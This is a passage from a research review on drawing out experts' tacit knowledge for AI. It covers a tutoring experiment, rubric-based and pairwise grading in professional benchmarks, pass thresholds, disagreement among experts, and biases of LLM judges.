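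The researchers then recruited 500 people online who had never tutored mathematics and randomly assigned them to five groups of 100. After reading their group's guidance and three example exchanges, participants wrote replies to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The researchers then subtracted the average score from an expert's score for the same mistake.

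| Guidance | People in the analysis | Points behind the experts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 (0.13 to 1.56) |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 (−0.28 to 1.13) |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without transcripts | 85 | 0.48 (−0.24 to 1.21) |
| Steps GPT-4o inferred from transcripts | 91 | −0.09 (−0.78 to 0.61) |
| The same, but limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 (−0.25 to 1.18) |

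Novices given the steps inferred from transcripts scored about the same as the experts and 0.52 points higher than novices given the interview steps, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself for 122 exchanges it had not seen before. With the transcript steps, its replies scored 0.25 points higher than with the interview steps and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies.

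Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. But about four fifths of the novices' advantage came from scores for caring (a difference of 0.82 points), and the difference in usefulness could easily be due to chance. The transcript steps tell a tutor to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement, whereas the interview steps mention encouragement only as one option in a long list. About 60% of replies in the transcript group opened with phrases like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% in the group whose steps GPT-4o had written without transcripts. Expert tutors surely know that children like encouragement and could say so if asked.

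Much of this advice was already in writing. GPT-4o's overall scores were not clearly different when it wrote its replies using general tips from two university teaching websites instead of the transcript steps. Replies based on the tips scored as well or better on caring but 0.40 and 0.60 points lower on usefulness. The gap in usefulness is the better evidence that the transcripts contained something specific about correcting mistakes in mathematics.

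The format of the guidance matters too. When GPT-4o had to fit what it inferred into three steps, the novices' advantage over the interview group disappeared. The interview steps are a scheme for classifying a tutor's choices, while the eight transcript steps are instructions a beginner can follow. A fairer comparison would have an editor rewrite the interviews as eight plain instructions.

GPT-4o both inferred the steps and graded the replies, so it might have favoured its own ideas. To check, the researchers had another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, grade the replies again, and the results were similar. They also repeated the experiment with model-written replies, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout. The transcript steps again beat the interview steps, but they were not clearly better than the steps each model wrote without transcripts. These newer models may already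 have learned from public text most of what the exchanges could teach them. With the weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the interview steps did better than anything the model inferred.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, eight mathematics tutors with an average of almost three years' experience rated 40 replies written by GPT-4o, novices and experts. Six tutors rated each reply, without knowing which guidance the writer had received. The rank correlation between their average ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall, where 1 would mean the same order. It was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more if the aim is for pupils to learn. This check tested GPT-4o's grading rather than the five kinds of guidance, so no human judges have confirmed the novices' half-point gain.

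No pupil read the novices' replies. A reply that scores well for caring might not help a pupil solve the next problem, and the study could not show whether the novices would remember the advice a week later. Cho and colleagues accept that tutoring is an unusually easy case, because an expert's behaviour is fairly structured and visible. In these exchanges, the pupil's mistake and the tutor's reply are both text.

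### What AI companies collect from professionals

Companies that make data for AI developers now gather expert work on a much larger scale than Feigenbaum's engineers could. For the benchmarks described earlier, these companies helped collect freelancers' finished projects and had tax specialists write client files and grading criteria. Most of this material resembles what one of the older methods produced and has similar weaknesses.

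| Material | Closest method | What it can capture | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work | Policy capturing | The choices the expert made | Rejected options and conversations with the client |
| An expert's correction of a weaker draft | Cho and colleagues' paired replies | Faults the expert would fix | Why they matter, and when to ignore them |
| Written grading criteria | An unprompted description | What the expert thinks to mention | Steps the expert performs automatically |
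| A recording of work with commentary | Thinking aloud | The order of the work, and some reasons | Quick judgments, and anything off screen |

Software can also ask experts about their decisions as they work, when the reasons are still fresh. *ClearFairy* (2025) describes a system that does this with creative professionals and stores their decisions along with the reasons. Eight of the participants suggested that novices could use such a collection, for example by looking up how a professional had handled a similar choice. A developer could also train a model on it. But questions interrupt the work, and people who have to justify a choice on the spot may invent a reason, as they do when thinking aloud.

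Buying expert work puts some unrecorded knowledge on record, but mainly for the company that buys it. In the invented profession from the second section, 40% of practice and 5% of the benchmark needed unrecorded knowledge, and the model did 40 points worse on such tasks, so the benchmark overstated its performance by 14 points. If a developer bought enough files to cover a quarter of that 40%, and its model then handled those tasks as well as it handled other recorded work, 30% of practice would still need unrecorded knowledge and the overstatement would fall to 10 points ((0.30 − 0.05) × 40). A rival without the files could have the same benchmark score and still do 14 points worse in practice than its score suggested.

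Purchases of this kind will be most useful for professions whose work is already done on a computer, such as law, finance and software, and less useful where the expert is responding to something in the room or outside it. A company that recorded everything on the forecaster's screen would still miss the buildings she was looking at through the window.

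## Turning expert standards into scores

Once expert work is collected, someone still has to decide what earns credit, how much each part counts and how good the whole must be. Most benchmark makers either mark each piece against a rubric or ask graders which of two pieces is better.

### How experts write a rubric

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 legal and financial professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria for marking them. The experts placed each criterion at one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then gave it a weight between −10 and +10. Negative weights penalised faults, such as discussing an irrelevant tax rule. Each criterion had to test one thing, include all the information a grader needed, and be a true-or-false statement on which most readers would agree.

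In one finance task, a user asks how a bank could keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without having to sell investments. The rubric includes these criteria:

- 10 points for the correct formula for the liquidity ratio
- 10 for at least three numerical warning signs
- 10 for all four of the steps to take after a warning
- 7 for at least two ways of changing the timing of payments
- 7 for using borrowing arranged in advance.

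The score is the total weight of the criteria a response meets, including any penalties, divided by the total of the positive weights. If these five were the only positive criteria, a response that met the first two and the last would score 27 ÷ 44, or 61%. An 8-point penalty for a serious error would reduce that to 19 ÷ 44, or 43%.

Exact thresholds make a rubric easier to apply but can replace the expert's judgment with something cruder. If a rubric gives ten points only for naming three warning signs, an answer that names two earns nothing, even if those two are the ones an experienced treasurer would watch.

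OpenAI's HealthBench, whose scoring method PRBench follows, consists of 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries between them, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had professionals write both the tasks and the criteria without AI, which took 10 to 20 hours per task. *Xpertbench* (2026) describes a less laborious process, in which a language model drafts the rubric from an expert's reference answer and experts revise it.

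| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria per task | Weights | How experts checked the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | 1,100 in law and finance | 10 to 30 | −10 to +10 | Other experts accepted 93.9% as accurate and relevant |
| ProfBench | 80 in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting | About 15 to 60 | 1 to 4 | Reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% |
| XpertBench | 1,346 in seven fields | Mostly 15 to 40 | 1 to 10 | At least one other expert reviewed each rubric; senior experts spot-checked about 30% of tasks |

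Reviewers may not notice that a criterion is missing from a list, even though they can easily correct one that is on it. The risk is greater when a model writes the first draft, because the expert starts from the model's list. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that rubrics generated by models still fall short of those written by experts.

### What a rubric leaves out

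Rules that make criteria easy to mark also discourage experts from including matters of taste. XpertBench dropped tasks whose marking relied on subjective preference. In ProfBench, only 3% of the criteria concern style, and those mostly cover formatting and clarity. Exam committees end up leaving out questions of judgment in much the same way.

Some standards are partly written down. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) distinguishes published marking guidelines from the habits markers develop through experience, such as a sense of how much evidence is "sufficient". A rubric can require sufficient evidence, but the grader still has to decide whether a particular answer provides it.

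A rubric can also penalise a good answer that its author did not foresee. Suppose a legal exam gives four points for question A and six for question B, and B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who gives good reasons for answering no can earn at most four of the ten points. If the examiner marks that answer out of four, a much shorter piece of work can earn full marks. Nagl argues that examiners need a separate rule for each path. Nagl also suggests reserving up to a tenth of the points for qualities such as an unforeseen but sound solution, and requiring a written reason whenever examiners award them. This would let experts reward qualities the rubric doesn't list, while limiting how much the score depends on one person's impression.

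### Choosing the better of two

Graders can avoid listing criteria altogether by comparing two pieces of work and choosing the better one. A lawyer can do this without being able to say why one memo is better. Researchers then use a statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model, to turn many such choices into scores. If A has quality score *a* and B has quality score *b*, the chance that A beats B is

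1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).

If *a* is 1.1 and *b* is 0, A wins 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. Suppose B beats a third memo, C, 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The model multiplies the odds, so A should beat C at 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This assumes that quality lies on a single scale. If graders prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for style and C to A for brevity, no set of scores will fit their choices. The scores are also relative, so the better of two memos may still be unfit to send to a client.

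*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested pairwise comparison against rubrics on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to write excellent, good and intermediate responses to each task, and 51 practising lawyers judged them. Each lawyer used a rubric on some tasks and pairwise comparison on others. The ranking from pairwise comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match. The ranking from rubric scores had a correlation of 0.150.

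Individual judgments differed much less. Lawyers favoured the response with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time when comparing directly and 54.2% when using rubrics. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 judgments per task, and combining them magnifies a small advantage. If 17 people vote independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time when each person is right 66.9% of the time, but only about 64% of the time when each is right 54.2% of the time.

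Part of the lawyers' advantage came from preferring longer responses, which were usually the better ones. To measure this, Yang and colleagues ran 300 more comparisons, regenerating the weaker response in each to reverse which was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the advantage over chance was associated with length. On that estimate, lawyers comparing responses of equal length would choose the better one about 56% of the time, close to the uncorrected 54% for rubrics. But a good legal memo may be longer because it covers more exceptions, so extra length isn't always padding.

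The study provides some evidence that rubrics miss tacit qualities. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so most criteria did not separate better work from worse. But pairwise comparison had a similar advantage among less experienced lawyers, who should have less tacit knowledge to apply. Pairwise comparison may be easier, or these rubrics may not have covered the qualities that the instructions to Claude changed.

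Lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, against 4.7 minutes to mark a response with a rubric. In GDPval, however, one comparison took over an hour on average, and Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine per task for each model. Over 220 tasks, that is 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, they would take one person about a year of full-time work. A grader who spends two minutes on a comparison costs far less but is more likely to rely on length and layout.

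### Where to set the pass mark

A benchmark maker who uses a rubric can report the average score or the share of responses that pass, and the two can give very different impressions of the same work. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Average score | Meets at least 19 | Meets all 20 |
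|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 39% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 74% | 36% |
| 98% | 98% | 94% | 67% |

The chance of meeting all 20 criteria at 95% each is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of missing exactly one is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, so the chance of meeting at least 19 is about 74%. *DAYJOB*'s 95% threshold would correspond to the "at least 19" column, and Epoch AI's standard, which requires all 20, to the last column. A model that improved from 95% to 98% per criterion would gain three points on average but 31 points under Epoch's rule, so a strict pass mark can make steady progress look sudden.

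In practice, mistakes are rarely independent. One model could average 95% by completing 19 tasks in 20 perfectly and failing the other outright, while another could get the same average by missing one of 20 equally weighted criteria on every task. If a task passes only when every criterion is met, the first model's pass rate is 95% and the second's is zero. An employer would probably prefer the first model if its failures were easy to spot, but couldn't identify it from the average score alone.

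Some benchmark makers combine the two approaches. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than ten. Its makers set this threshold with physicians' help. The threshold excludes very incomplete answers, but a response could pass it and still contain a dangerous mistake.

Legal examiners use the term "cardinal error" for a mistake that should fail an answer by itself. Nagl describes a Polish study that used an LLM to grade three model-written judgments from an exam for a public-procurement appeals board. The LLM had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave the judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The official committee had failed all three for cardinal errors, with 8 to 37 points. A rule listing the cardinal errors in advance might have prevented this gap, though nobody tested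 one. Examiners also disagree about which errors should count as cardinal.

### When experts disagree

GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and its automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The measure counts a tie against a win as half an agreement. Two graders who chose winners by tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to re-rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. In 23% of these second ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's version.

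If such disagreement is random, adding graders solves the problem. When 17 American law professors marked the same essays in a 1968 study that Nagl describes, the reliability of a single professor's marks was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* graders as

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the reliability of one. Three professors would reach 0.81, and 17 would reach 0.96, the figure the study reported for the whole group.

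Averaging works less well when experts belong to different schools of practice. Suppose half of a panel of surgeons would operate on a patient and half would wait, all with good reasons. A model that recommends either course gets half marks, and adding more surgeons to the panel only makes that score more precise. German examination law, by contrast, forbids examiners from marking a well-argued, defensible solution as wrong, though they can still give a weakly argued one fewer points.

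The two kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart in HealthBench's data. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts on whether a response met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Consistent differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or was random.

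Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or used ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the only uncertainty was a medical question without a settled answer. Perhaps physicians can agree that a response should admit that the evidence is unclear, but have to guess when the patient's age is missing. Better-written cases should therefore reduce disagreement, though this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

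The low figure for strictness does not rule out schools of practice, because physicians from two schools could be equally strict overall but object to different responses. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people to grade the same work again weeks later. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis of a borderline breast condition only 53% of the time, which suggests a lot of noise. If graders repeated their verdicts but still disagreed with each other, each side could explain its reasons and say whether the other's view was acceptable practice. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, and 94% of cases had only two graders.

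The wording of the criteria also affects how consistently experts apply them. ProfBench's experts agreed almost perfectly on whether responses met the criteria, with a kappa of 0.912 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Many of those criteria only require the grader to check that a report states a particular fact. In PRBench, more of the criteria probably require interpretation. Experts accepted nearly all of them as valid but applied them less consistently, with a kappa of only 0.589 between two experts' verdicts.

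### Whether LLM judges reward polish

With a detailed rubric, an LLM judge can match an individual expert. Akyürek and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with those of two experts at an average kappa of 0.605, slightly higher than the experts' agreement with each other. This shows that a model can apply written standards, but not that it shares the experts' unwritten ones.

Comparing judges with and without a rubric is more informative. In the GradeLegal study, which Nagl reviews, an LLM judge marked German law students' answers. Its agreement with human graders was 0.31 in criminal law and 0.58 in public law without a model solution or marking scheme, and 0.60 and 0.91 with both. GPT-5 depended less on a rubric when marking American law exams. Its marks correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 without the professor's rubric and 0.78 to 0.93 with it. GPT-5 therefore seems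 to apply some of the standard without being given it. But students' answers vary widely in quality, and a model with legal knowledge can rank many of them correctly without a professor's finer judgment.

Benchmarks usually need a model to judge other models' work, which may be harder than judging human work. *BenGER* (2026) tested model judges on solutions to German legal cases. GPT-5.4-mini's marks correlated at 0.76 with the average of blind human reviewers. The study also formally tested whether it could replace a human grader, by comparing its marks with those of the expert who had created each case. It passed on solutions written by people but failed on those written by language models. The correlation for whether the legal result was correct fell from 0.76 on human work to 0.62 on model work. The judge may have missed the models' errors because the writing was fluent. But the sample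 was small, and correlations also fall when the pieces of work are closer in quality.

An LLM judge may also favour its own family of models. Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing each judge's marks with experts' marks on responses from three models. The gap in bias between the models a judge favoured most and least was 13.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.9 for the larger GPT-4.1. Choosing a judge carefully can therefore remove most of this bias. GDPval's automatic grader, which uses GPT-5, agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's stronger models.

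Scoring against detailed criteria limits how much a response gains from being longer. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to write more, its reports became 32% longer but scored only 1.1 points higher. HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). This discourages padding but could also penalise a response that is longer because it includes a warning the patient needs.

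LLM judges can also side too readily with the majority. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar-exam answers in which three examiners disagreed on points the marking rules did not cover. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave marks in or near the range the majority favoured, and none reproduced the defensible minority view. A benchmark that used such judges might produce very consistent scores while penalising a legitimate school of practice.

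These studies used judges from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and newer models may do better. Researchers could test them by having them grade four versions of the same tax memo, with and without a warning that good advisers would add unprompted, each in both plain and polished prose. The rubric would not mention the warning. If a judge gave more credit for the polish than for the warning, while experienced advisers did the reverse, the judge would be rewarding presentation over the unwritten standard.
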